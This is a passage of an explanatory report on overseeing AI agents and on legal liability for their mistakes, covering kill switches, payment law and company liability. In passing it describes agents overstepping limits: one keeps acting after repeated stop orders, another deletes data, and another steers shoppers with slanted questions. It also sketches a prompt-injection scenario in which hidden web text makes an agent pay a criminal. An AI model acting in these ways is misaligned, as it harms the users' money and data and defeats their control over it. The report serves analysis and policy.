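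Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an internal account as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not tell where the trades came from. They searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

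Knight's staff saw the trouble almost at once but did not understand it, and they made it worse when they tried to fix it. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its unwanted positions came to more than 3,000 times the account's limit, so even a crude automatic block would have prevented nearly all of the loss. Knight knew how to build one, because some strategies in one of its trading groups already shut down automatically when they hit their loss limits. It also had a warning in October 2011, when leftover test data caused a loss of nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not ask whether other systems could send bad orders.

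### Pre-trade limits and kill switches

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under the market access rule. The rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block an order before it reaches the market if it would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also block orders that seem to be duplicates or to have the wrong price or size. Brokers must review the controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year.

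The EU's equivalent, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), requires pre-trade controls, real-time alerts during trading and post-trade controls, which closely match the stages of oversight for a service agent. The pre-trade controls include price bands, maximum order sizes and a cap on the number of messages. A firm must also limit how many times an algorithm can repeat a strategy before the system switches itself off until a named member of staff restarts it. A similar rule would work well for a shopping agent, which could be suspended after three identical orders in an hour until its owner reviews them.

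The regulation's chapter on the *Resilience of Trading Systems* adds a "kill functionality", which means an investment firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, something Knight's staff could not do. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, confirms that the kill functionality must cover every trading venue where the firm has orders.

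Trading venues need a kill function of their own. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) lets a venue cancel a member's orders if the member asks because a technical problem prevents it from doing so itself, or if the order book contains mistaken duplicates. This means somebody other than the owner of the faulty software can stop it. For a shopping agent, the bank or card network is best placed to do this.

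This kind of kill switch only cancels orders that have not yet gone through. Knight's orders were turning into trades within minutes, so cancelling the rest would probably have achieved little unless someone also stopped the router from sending more. Knight would still have had to deal with the shares it had already bought. In February, ESMA (2026) issued a new briefing for national supervisors that covers pre-trade controls and testing and touches on the use of AI in trading.

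### Stopping halfway

Stopping a service agent can be messier than stopping a trading system, because one errand may involve several companies. An agent booking a trip might receive an order to stop after buying the outbound flight but before buying the return, which would leave the traveller with a one-way ticket. The agent could reduce this risk by reserving both flights before paying for either, and by leaving any irreversible steps until last.

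If an agent is shut down after sending £900 to a plumber but before the receipt arrives, the owner does not know whether the plumber has the money, and the restarted agent may pay again. Programmers guard against this by giving each payment a unique reference, so that the bank can recognise a repeated request and ignore it. The reference has to be stored outside the agent's memory, or the restarted agent will create a new one. A good stop procedure also lets the agent finish or abandon its current action, then gives the owner a list of what has gone through and what has not. The bank's records are a better source for that list than the agent.

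Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state. It works well for records that have been backed up, as it eventually did for PocketOS, but it did not help the drivers who had already turned up to collect a car, and it cannot unsend 500 text messages. When other companies are involved, undoing an action means asking for a refund or making a reverse transaction, often at a loss. Knight could sell the shares it had bought by mistake, but it lost $460 million getting out of those positions. Paying for reversibility in advance can therefore be worthwhile. For example, an agent can be told to prefer a refundable fare that costs £20 more, so that its owner can cheaply undo a mistaken booking.

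A confirmation delay gives people time to cancel an irreversible action before it takes effect, as with Railway's 48-hour wait before a deletion. But the delay helps only if someone checks during it, and at Knight, warnings went unread for an hour and a half. Delays also rule out some of the errands people most want an agent to do, such as buying sought-after concert tickets.

A spending cap applies even when nobody is watching the agent, but it won't recover money already spent or help with a leaked address or a deleted file.

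### Defaults for consumers and companies

Most people never change a product's settings, so the maker's default often decides how much oversight an agent gets. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans from 14 August 2026. On its Enterprise plan, a person still approved actions unless administrators chose otherwise. Anthropic said then that it planned to change this within about a month, but in late October it was still promising to email administrators before any switch. It also announced in October that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps, again for individual and Team plans first. Administrators can fix the mode for a whole organisation or turn auto mode off, while individuals control only their own settings.

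Private users have therefore lost the routine approval step sooner than large companies. If people really catch only one dangerous command in seven, this is a smaller loss than it sounds. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen the mode themselves, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work they were doing. Auto mode missed 12% of the synthetic attacks that the testing company Apollo Research tried against it, and 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

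For shopping agents, by contrast, ConsumerAffairs recommends approving every purchase and setting firm spending limits where the service allows it, and using the agent only for research if the service offers neither. It reports that NatWest and Bank of America are among the banks warning about the risks. Its advice is consistent with the experiments on programmers, because a household makes a few purchases a week while a programmer may face hundreds of commands a day. Most people can also judge a seller, an item and a price.

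Mills expects that staff in financial firms will eventually become observers, as Knight's staff already were. For the role to work, the system has to raise an alarm when it crosses a limit, and the observer needs the authority to shut it down without waiting for anyone to find the cause.

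## Who bears the loss from a wrong payment

A customer tells her agent to pay a $400 electricity bill, but it misplaces a decimal point and sends $4,000. No spending cap stops the payment, so she is $3,600 out of pocket.

Usually the electricity company will refund the excess or hold it as credit. Payment law matters when the payee refuses, goes bankrupt or disappears. The loss may then fall on the customer, her bank or the business that received the money. She may also have a claim against the agent's provider under other law. Under the payment rules, who bears the loss depends largely on whether the payment counts as unauthorised.

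### Unauthorised, mistaken, regretted and fraudulently induced payments

An unauthorised transaction is a payment that the law treats as made without the account holder's authority, so the holder gets a refund or bears only a capped loss. The usual example is a thief paying with a stolen card. In a mistaken payment, someone who is allowed to pay gets the amount or the payee wrong, or pays twice. A regretted payment goes through as instructed, but the payer wishes it had not. In a fraudulently induced payment, a deception leads someone to send money or hand over the means of sending it.

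A customer who types an extra zero and pays $4,000 instead of $400 has plainly made a mistake. If her agent adds the zero, she can also truthfully say that she never authorised $4,000. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) gives similar examples, such as an agent that misreads an update and pays a genuine invoice twice. Such payments can pass every security check without being what the user asked for.

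Regret is also harder to separate from error. If the Boston traveller disputed the 35-minute change in Chicago, the airline would reply that the traveller just regretted the purchase. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a briefing by the US law firm Goodwin, discusses a similar booking and suggests the user could argue that a usable ticket was an unspoken condition.

### Actual, implied and apparent authority

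Actual authority is what the principal has given the agent, either expressly or by implication. Implied authority covers what the agent needs to do to carry out an express instruction. An agent told to "pay the $400 bill" has express authority to pay $400 and might have implied authority to pay a $2 card fee if there were no other way to pay, but it has no actual authority to pay $4,000.

Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led somebody else to believe. Suppose a company dismisses an office manager who has bought stationery on its account for years, but does not tell the shop. If she places one more order, the shop can probably make the company pay. Similarly, if the customer lets an agent use her card, she gives the electricity company reason to believe the payment is hers. Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook* explains that agency law attributes an agent's act to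 the principal if the agent had any of these forms of authority.

The US rule for bank accounts refers only to actual authority, while the credit card rule refers to actual, implied and apparent authority.

### $4,000 from a US bank account

The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing regulation, Regulation E, protect consumers who pay by debit card, bank app or online bill payment. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021) define an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates "without actual authority to initiate the transfer" and "from which the consumer receives no benefit".

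The definition may not protect the customer, even though her agent had actual authority to send only $400. It excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer "furnished" the access device, unless she has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. An access device is a "card, code, or other means of access to a consumer's account", which includes a password.

Under the regulation's official commentary, when a consumer gives the device and some authority to a person "who exceeds the authority given, the consumer is fully liable for the transfers" until she notifies the bank. BankersOnline, a website for bank staff, quoted this comment in answer to a question about a customer whose daughter had used a card for her own legal expenses and then to get her boyfriend out of jail. It concluded that the bank did not have to refund the bail. If the same comment applies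 to an agent with the customer's password, the customer bears the loss.

She may also fail the "no benefit" condition. If the electricity company credits the extra $3,600 to her account, she has received something for it. Lande (2026), who writes for banks, expects in *New Reg E Liability* that this condition will be an obstacle for people who dispute agents' purchases. The condition would not be an obstacle if the agent had paid a stranger.

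How much the customer could lose depends heavily on how the payment is classified. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) sets out the limits for a lost or stolen access device. If a thief had used a stolen debit card to send the $4,000, and the customer had told her bank within two business days of learning of the theft, she would lose at most $50. If she had waited longer, and the thief had sent the money after those two days, the limit would usually be $500. Her liability becomes unlimited only for transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing the first unauthorised one, if prompt notice would have prevented them. When the agent sends the money, she could be liable for the full $4,000 immediately.

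Telling the bank that the agent no longer has permission can still protect the customer against later payments. If the agent sends $4,000 on Monday, the customer notifies her bank on Tuesday, and the agent sends another $4,000 on Wednesday, Wednesday's payment is unauthorised even under the commentary on helpers who exceed their permission. Telling only the agent to stop, as Summer Yue did three times, would not have the same effect, because the exclusion ends when the bank receives notice.

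The customer could also report an "incorrect" transfer, which Regulation E lists as a separate kind of error. The bank would reply that it sent the amount in the instruction. Her claim would be much stronger if the bank had agreed to enforce a $500 limit on the agent and then let $4,000 through.

### $4,000 on a US credit card

Regulation Z, which covers consumer credit, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. This definition is worse for the customer than Regulation E's, because the issuer can win by showing apparent authority alone. Goodwin thinks the standard arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions.

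Card contracts often include a term that charges the cardholder for transactions by people she lets use the account. A Citibank agreement does so "even if you did not intend to be responsible for those Transactions".

A credit card customer can still dispute a charge for goods or services that she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed, an option that a bank account does not offer. She would argue that the company charged her $4,000 for $400 worth of electricity. She must write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge, and she need not pay the disputed part while the issuer investigates. If she succeeds, Goodwin expects the merchant to bear the loss in practice.

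Goodwin worries that some shoppers will abuse this route by presenting ordinary regret as a failure of delivery. Merchants with too many reversed payments risk penalties or losing their payment processor. A shop that sold exactly what an agent ordered may therefore pay for a bad instruction. It can reduce the risk by making its return terms clear before the agent pays, but only if the agent shows them to the user.

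The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most US states have adopted, has a rule for people who make an error while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent. The rule could help a shopper who mistypes an order to a shop's software and gets no chance to correct it, but it is less help here because the customer's own software made the error.

### $4,000 from a US business

Regulation E protects only consumers, so a small firm whose agent overpays a supplier by bank transfer must rely on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. The Code is a set of model commercial laws that every state has adopted in similar form. The bank and the firm can agree on a "commercially reasonable" security procedure. If the bank follows that procedure in good faith, the payment generally binds the firm even if nobody at the firm authorised it.

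A firm can sometimes avoid the loss by proving that the order was not sent by anyone it had entrusted with payments or by anyone who gained access through a source it controlled. That exception is meant for outside hackers, so a firm that connected the agent to its own bank account would have trouble using it.

Article 4A has a separate rule for errors, including sending too much. A firm can avoid paying the excess if it had agreed with its bank on a procedure for detecting such errors, the firm followed the procedure and the bank did not, and the procedure would have caught the mistake. Citi's online agreement (2026), which also covers small businesses, rules this out because its procedures are "not intended to detect errors in the content of your instructions". A firm that uses agents could ask its bank to agree to hold any payment of more than twice a supplier's usual bill. If the bank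 then forgot to hold such a payment, it might have to bear the excess and try to recover it from the supplier.

According to Goodwin, Article 4A also governs all wire transfers, including those made by consumers. An agent that pays a household bill by wire instead of through the bank's bill-payment service could therefore leave its principal without the protection of Regulation E. Few people would think to specify the payment method.

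### £4,000 in the UK and the EU

The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 implement the EU directive PSD2, so the rules in EU countries are similar. A payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the form agreed with the bank. A customer who told an agent to pay £400 did not consent to £4,000 in any ordinary sense. But if the agreed form was a password and a code, and the agent supplied both, the bank will argue that she consented.

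If a payment was unauthorised, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day, but it can make the customer bear up to £35 (€50 in the EU) if somebody stole or misused her card or other means of payment. If she denies authorising a payment, the bank's record that her credentials were used is not necessarily enough to prove that she authorised it.

In the UK, a customer bears the whole loss if she acted fraudulently, or if she failed to protect her credentials deliberately or through gross negligence. A bank would probably cite her decision to give the agent her password. Under Regulation E in the US, a consumer who writes her PIN on her debit card is still protected if a thief uses it, because the CFPB does not allow banks to increase her liability for negligence. However, she loses that protection if she knowingly gives the card to a careless helper. The UK has no equivalent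 rule that automatically makes her liable whenever a helper exceeds their authority.

UK and EU banks must also apply strong customer authentication when a customer starts an electronic payment, unless an exemption applies. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) explains that this requires at least two independent factors from three categories: something the customer knows, has or is. For remote payments, the approval must also be tied to a specific amount and payee. If the customer approved £400 and £4,000 left her account, she should have a good claim to a refund. If her phone displayed £4,000 and she tapped "approve" without reading it, the payment was probably authorised, though mistaken. The experiments on approval requests suggest this could happen quite often.

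An agent can also pay through a payment initiation service, a licensed firm that starts payments from a customer's bank account with her consent. If such a payment is unauthorised, her bank still has to refund her first, so she does not have to work out which company's software failed. The bank can then recover the money from the firm if the firm was at fault.

The UK has a separate reimbursement scheme for fraud. If a criminal tricks a consumer into sending money, the sending bank must reimburse her in most cases, up to £85,000, and the receiving bank pays half of the reimbursement. Freshfields suggests that regulators might treat fraud involving agents in a similar way. The scheme does not cover the overpaid electricity bill, because nobody deceived anyone. It is less clear whether it would apply if a criminal's fake invoice deceived only the agent, because the scheme was designed for deceived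 people.

Besides their rights under payment law, UK and EU consumers can generally cancel an online purchase of goods within 14 days without giving a reason. If an agent buys the wrong headphones, cancelling may be more useful than arguing about whether the agent had authority to buy them. This right does not cover flights or overpaid bills.

| How the money left | Main question | Likely result for the principal |
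|---|---|---|
| US consumer's bank account (Regulation E) | Did the consumer give the agent the means of access? | Probably bears the loss until the bank is told to stop accepting the agent's payments |
| US credit card (Regulation Z) | Did the agent have actual, implied or apparent authority? | The $50 limit probably does not apply, but a dispute over what the merchant delivered may succeed |
| US business transfer (Article 4A) | Did the bank follow the agreed security procedure? | The firm probably bears the loss |
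| UK or EU consumer's bank account | Did the payer consent to this payment in the agreed form? | Unsettled; refund if not, unless the payer was grossly negligent |

### Does handing over a login authorise everything that follows?

Goodwin considers disputes between users and their banks "largely settled". In its view, a user who gives credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for what follows unless the user has told the bank to stop or the bank has breached its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade group, however, writes that the limit on consumers' liability "may not apply when agents are involved" and describes this as a gap in the law.

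The opposing argument is that an agent told to pay $400 has no "actual authority" to send $4,000, and that Congress passed the statute to protect consumers. The statute also bars agreements that waive its protections and requires the bank to prove that a transfer was authorised. The CFPB applies the ban on waivers to bank contracts. In its view, an agreement cannot restrict a consumer's rights beyond what the law provides, though a consumer may in some circumstances have given a third party actual authority.

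For a simple overpayment by an agent that has the customer's password, the banks have the better argument. The exclusion for people who were given the means of access is in the statute itself, so the bank can rely on it without a contract. The ban on waivers protects only the rights that remain after that exclusion.

Chargeflow (2026), a company that handles payment disputes, points out that Regulation E does not settle whether an agent counts as a person with authority to transfer funds. This gap may help the customer less than it seems to. Even if software is not a person, a bank can argue that the customer gave her password to the company behind the agent, or that the agent was her tool and she initiated the transfer herself. Under either argument, the transfer is not unauthorised.

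A customer might have a stronger case if she never shared a password. In Visa's scheme, the network issues the agent's card token, so a lawyer could argue that she did not "furnish" it, though a court might well answer that she asked Visa to issue it. A signed mandate limited to $400 would be excellent evidence of what she authorised. But if the bank's liability is the same when the agent exceeds that limit, the mandate would be more useful in a claim against the agent's provider.

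The customer has a much stronger case when an outsider steals her credentials from the agent's provider. In a CFPB example, a consumer shares account details with a merchant, lender or employer, and a fraudster steals them by hacking that third party's computers. CFPB treats the fraudster's transfer as unauthorised. There seems to be little reason to treat it differently because the hacked company supplied an AI agent.

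Prompt injection falls between these cases. Suppose hidden text on a web page persuades an agent to send $4,000 to a criminal. The agent had the password and made the payment, and the criminal never had the password. A bank would compare the agent to a helper who exceeded their authority. The customer would reply that the criminal gained control of her account through fraud, and CFPB does not treat consumers as having "furnished" access when someone obtained it by deceiving them. CFPB's examples do not resolve the dispute, because in all of them the criminal obtains the means of access.

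Lande suggests a broader claim, that a consumer was fraudulently induced to give an agent her details on the premise that it would not make absurd purchases, such as 260 chicken nuggets. That claim might succeed if the provider lied about what its agent could do, but a mistake by an honestly described agent is not fraud.

### What the contracts add

Wells Fargo applied the same approach to human helpers before it wrote terms for AI agents. Under its *Online Access Agreement* (2026), effective from May, customers were responsible for transactions by anyone they appointed to use their accounts, "including those you did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited this.

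Under terms that took effect on 24 November, Wells Fargo may treat requests from a third-party AI tool "as if they came directly from" the customer (*We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, 2026). According to the National Law Review (2026), a new section of the agreement also disclaims any duty to monitor agents and describes their use as "at your own risk".

The most unusual part concerns revocation. Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish news report, explains that customers must withdraw an agent's authority in time, keep proof that they did, and show it to the bank if asked. They remain responsible until the bank has been notified. The bank's reason is that customers can grant and withdraw permission outside its systems, where it cannot see the change. That is a fair reason to require notice, but Regulation E's exclusion ends when the consumer notifies the bank, and does not mention proof.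 If a customer calls the bank but has no screenshot, the bank would have difficulty using this clause to make her pay for later transfers.

Realtid also relays a question from Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, about a customer who can prove she told her agent to stop, but whose agent kept making transfers. If she had also told the bank, the later transfers should be unauthorised. If she had told only the agent, she would probably be liable despite her proof.

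Citi's new section on AI agents dates from the same month. It cautions customers against using third-party agents in their accounts and treats everything such an agent does as authorised, even if it contradicts the customer's instructions. Citi defines an agent as software that takes "autonomous, semi-autonomous, or non-autonomous action" on a customer's behalf. Read literally, this would include much ordinary software. The section does not apply to tools that Citi provides.

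Citi also treats actions as authorised when someone else gets the customer's credentials through a leak by the agent, and it disclaims any obligation to investigate. These are the weakest parts of the clause for transfers covered by Regulation E, because a leak followed by theft closely resembles the CFPB's example of a hacked merchant, and a bank must investigate promptly when a consumer reports an error. The section makes customers responsible for actions that "exceed the authority granted by you except as otherwise permitted under applicable law", so Citi acknowledges that the law may limit at least part of it.

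Chase's revised agreement takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under it, according to the National Law Review, a customer who gives an AI agent access authorises everything the agent does, and Chase will treat the agent's instructions as the customer's own. Realtid reports that Chase's and Wells Fargo's terms apply only as far as the law allows. PNC's terms, effective in December, prohibit third-party agents from carrying out transactions unless the bank specifically permits them, according to EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts*. Breaching that prohibition would not by itself remove a consumer's rights under Regulation E.

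Retailers have made similar changes. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that Target revised its terms in March 2026 to treat purchases through AI agents as authorised by the customer. The change helps Target argue that a sale is valid and contest a card dispute, but it does not bind the customer's card issuer, which has its own duties under Regulation Z.

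In most of these contracts, the clause making the customer responsible for an agent's simple mistake adds little to what the statute already provides. Such clauses matter more to small businesses, which cannot rely on the ban on waivers. They may also discourage consumers from reporting losses that the bank would have to refund, since a consumer who has read that every agent action is "authorized by You" may not bother to call.

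### Cover for agent errors

American Express, by contrast, is the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI, according to Kiplinger, a personal finance publication. State of AI reports that the company launched this cover, called Agent Purchase Protection, in April 2026.

Cover for errors differs from the "zero liability" promises that card networks typically make. As Benton explains, those promises apply to unauthorised transactions, so a customer whose agent bought the wrong thing must first show that nobody with authority made the purchase. Cover for errors removes that requirement, but it is a voluntary benefit from one company, and a card benefit would not help the customer whose agent overpaid from her bank account.

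Kiplinger also reports a security executive's suggestion to give the agent a separate bank account with a limited balance. If that account held $600 and had no overdraft, the bank would normally reject the $4,000 payment. The electricity bill would remain unpaid, but the customer would have no lost money to recover.

### What regulators and courts have decided

The CFPB's answers date mostly from 2021 and do not mention AI agents. Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance on agents as of November 2026. The National Law Review reports that US regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions and indicated that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying. Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked how existing law applies to AI in finance. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), one of the respondents, replied in August.

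In its July 2026 consultation on payment services, the UK government asks whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised transactions need to change for agents. Ashfords argues that users will not trust agents if they bear the risk of every payment the system technically permits, and that useful services may become uneconomic if providers bear the risk of every unexpected outcome. It would divide the loss according to the quality of the permissions and safeguards and how each party behaved. That seems fair, but working out the division would often cost more than $3,600. A fixed rule, like the UK's equal split of fraud losses between banks, would be cruder but much cheaper to apply.

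No court appears to have decided who pays when a consumer's AI agent sends the wrong amount, and State of AI and Realtid both report that the question is untested. There may also have been few losses so far. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*, from October, notes that the reports behind the banks' restrictions do not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or customer losses. Bank of America was still working out who would be liable for payments an agent authorises.

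## When a company answers for its own agent

The customer who overpaid her electricity bill was using her own agent. The electricity company may also have an agent that answers questions, sets prices or decides refunds. If that agent makes a mistake, she needs to know whether its words and acts count as the company's.

Attribution identifies the person behind an agent's output, as UNCITRAL (2025), the UN's trade law commission, explains in the guide to its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*. Liability is a separate question. If a shop's agent rejects a refund claim, attribution makes this the shop's rejection, whoever wrote the software. Whether the shop owes money depends on whether the customer was entitled to a refund.

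The agent cannot answer for its actions in the shop's place because it owns nothing, so nobody would lose money if a court ordered it to pay. Lawmakers could make agents legal persons, as they did with companies, but a shop could then leave its riskiest promises to an agent with no money to honour them. An agent also cannot reliably explain its actions, as the PocketOS case showed.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

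The best-known ruling on attribution is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian decision by the Civil Resolution Tribunal. On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died in Ontario, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that someone who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page on which the airline said it did not accept claims after travel.

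Moffatt bought a ticket from Vancouver to Toronto for C$794.98 and, five days later, a ticket back for C$845.38. An Air Canada employee had told Moffatt by telephone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. Moffatt applied for a refund of the difference on 17 November. The following February, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

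Moffatt took the claim to the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. Air Canada argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Taken literally, this would also have excused the airline from liability for anything its human staff told customers. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, summed up the argument as a claim that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", a phrase commentators often repeat, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just a part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

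Although Air Canada was responsible for what its chatbot said, Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which required a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, because it could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could argue that it had been careful, though the argument would be hard to win if its website contradicted the chatbot.

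Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but did not submit them, so that defence failed. The decision therefore leaves open whether a clear term could protect a company.

Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, or $812.02 in total. The damages appear to be $20 too low. The two fares add up to $1,640.36, not the $1,630.36 in the decision, and the parts of the reduced outbound fare come to $464.23, not $474.23.

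Business Law Today points out that the Moffatt decision did not come from a court. Sookman's (2024) commentary as a lawyer, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls it an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. That seems right, since the airline never gave a reason for treating its chatbot differently from the rest of its website. If the software had sold the ticket and promised the refund as part of the sale, Moffatt could have claimed under the contract without proving carelessness.

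### Agents that another company built

Many shops rent their agents from a provider. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, states in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) that a business is responsible for an agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. A retailer with a turnover of £80 million could therefore be fined up to £8 million over an agent it rents for a few hundred pounds a month.

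It makes sense to hold the shop responsible, because it chose the provider and can switch the agent off. The customer chose the shop and has probably never heard of the provider.

The CMA expects businesses to check a supplier's work before using an agent, to monitor the agent, and to tell customers they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions. It also expects them to fix problems quickly, especially when an agent deals with many people. For example, if a shop allows returns for 60 days but its agent refuses them after 14, the agent would wrongly turn away more customers before anyone noticed than an employee making the same mistake at one till.

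The CMA also warns businesses against letting their agents mislead customers by omission. According to the law firm Ashurst, the CMA has indicated that an agent probably breaks the law if it steers, pressures or misleads consumers in a way that harms their economic interests. The headphone assistant in Li's experiment asked truthful questions that avoided the feature the shopper cared about. A UK retailer that slanted its agent's questions this way would be taking a real legal risk.

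### Contracts that no person has read

An agent can also commit a company to a sale. The main US law on this is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two electronic agents can make a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed the terms. A person can also make a contract with a company's agent, for example by clicking a button they know will complete a purchase.

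A contract normally requires two parties who intend to agree, and software has no intent in the legal sense. Under the Act's official comments, the company's intention comes from its decision to program and use the machine. The comments treat the electronic agent as a tool, so its acts are those of the person using it.

UNCITRAL's model law, a template that countries can adopt, reaches the same result. Article 5 prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because no person reviewed it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to whoever uses the system for that purpose. UNCITRAL lists factors that can help identify that person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A shop that rents an agent to sell its goods would normally be the user, even if the agent produces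 an unexpected result.

Article 10 prevents a company from excusing a breach of the law solely because it used an automated system. If Claudius had gone ahead with its illegal onion contract in a country with this rule, the shop could not have used the software as its only excuse.

### A $900 laptop for $9

Suppose a shop's agent offers a $900 laptop for $9. A shopper pays at once, and the shop refuses to deliver.

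Under the US Act, the agent and the shopper have made a contract, and the price counts as the shop's. Section 10 covers errors, but its rule for individuals who make a mistake does not help the shop, because the company's own software made this one. Another rule protects a party that followed an agreed procedure for catching errors when the other party did not, but shops and shoppers rarely agree on one. That leaves the ordinary law of mistake. A US court will generally release a party from a contract made by serious mistake if that party did not bear the risk and the other side had reason to know of the mistake, as the shopper did at a price of $9.

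Article 8 of the model law, an optional provision, covers this problem. The shopper cannot rely on the agent's price if the shop could not reasonably have expected it and the shopper knew, or should have known, that the shop did not expect it.

| Price of the $900 laptop | Could the shop have expected it? | Should the shopper have known something was wrong? | Likely result under Article 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
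| $9 | No | Yes | The shop need not deliver |
| $450 | Perhaps not | Probably not, since shops do hold half-price sales | The shop must deliver |
| $810 | Yes | No | The shop must deliver |
| $9, after weeks of similar sales | Yes | Yes | Article 8 does not help the shop |

The last row matters for agents with known weaknesses. A company that had watched its agent give away goods for a month could hardly call the next giveaway unexpected. It might still avoid being bound under the ordinary law of mistake, which Article 8 leaves in place, but the shopper would argue that the company had accepted the risk by leaving the agent running.

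These tests are harder to apply when the shopper also uses an agent, because perhaps nobody saw the price. The test in Article 8 is what the shopper ought to have known, so a shopper who didn't look would not automatically win. UNCITRAL's drafters considered a general rule for determining the state of mind of people who act through software, but left the question to judges.

Companies can settle much of this in advance, because Article 8 applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise. According to the European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, the institute and UNCITRAL are preparing standard terms for businesses that contract through automated systems. A shop could also set a hard limit that blocks any sale below cost, which would prevent the $9 laptop sale and any dispute over it.

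### Recovering the loss from the provider

A shop that has to honour its agent's prices will want the provider to pay. UNCITRAL states that attribution under the model law does not affect any claim against the provider. But the shop has to compensate its customers first, and its claim depends mainly on its contract with the provider.

Providers often cap what they will pay, for example at the fees they received over the previous 12 months. Suppose a shop pays $500 a month, and its agent sells 200 laptops priced at $900 for $450 each. The shop has lost $90,000 in revenue, but the cap limits its claim to $6,000, even if the provider admits its software was at fault. The contract may also exclude lost profits, which could shrink the claim further. If the provider rents its language model from another company, its contract with that company probably has a cap too, so most of a large loss tends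 to stay with the shop.

*CMA publishes guidance on the use of agentic AI*, a note by the law firm Knights, advises businesses to negotiate the right to audit a supplier and to obtain remedies if problems arise. A supermarket chain may be able to negotiate these rights, but a corner shop that signs up online will usually have to accept the supplier's standard terms. UK courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap on liability in those terms, though the shop would have to go to court to learn whether its cap is enforceable.

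The shop could also sue for negligence by arguing that the provider failed to take reasonable care. The claim is easiest to make if the provider knew of a fault and ignored it. It is much harder if a generally reliable model produced one strange answer, because the shop has to show what a careful provider would have done differently. The contract's cap may also apply to this claim.

The shop's customers have no contract with the provider, so its cap would not normally bind them. But common-law courts are reluctant to award damages for negligence that costs someone money without injuring them or damaging their property. Moffatt succeeded partly because the airline was dealing directly with its own customer.

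### EU product liability from 9 December 2026

In the EU, a stricter form of liability applies to some harms under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December that year, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The injured person has to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

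The directive counts software as a product. According to its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, this includes software that people use over the internet, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

| What a defective agent does | Does the directive cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
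| Orders food containing nuts for a user with a recorded allergy, who falls ill | Yes | Personal injury |
| Lets a flat freeze, so that a pipe bursts and ruins the tenant's furniture | Yes | Damage to private property |
| Deletes the only copy of a family's photographs | Yes | Destruction of private data |
| Deletes a company's customer records | No | Only people can claim, and not for data they use professionally |
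| Buys the wrong flight or overpays a bill | Probably not | The user has lost only money |

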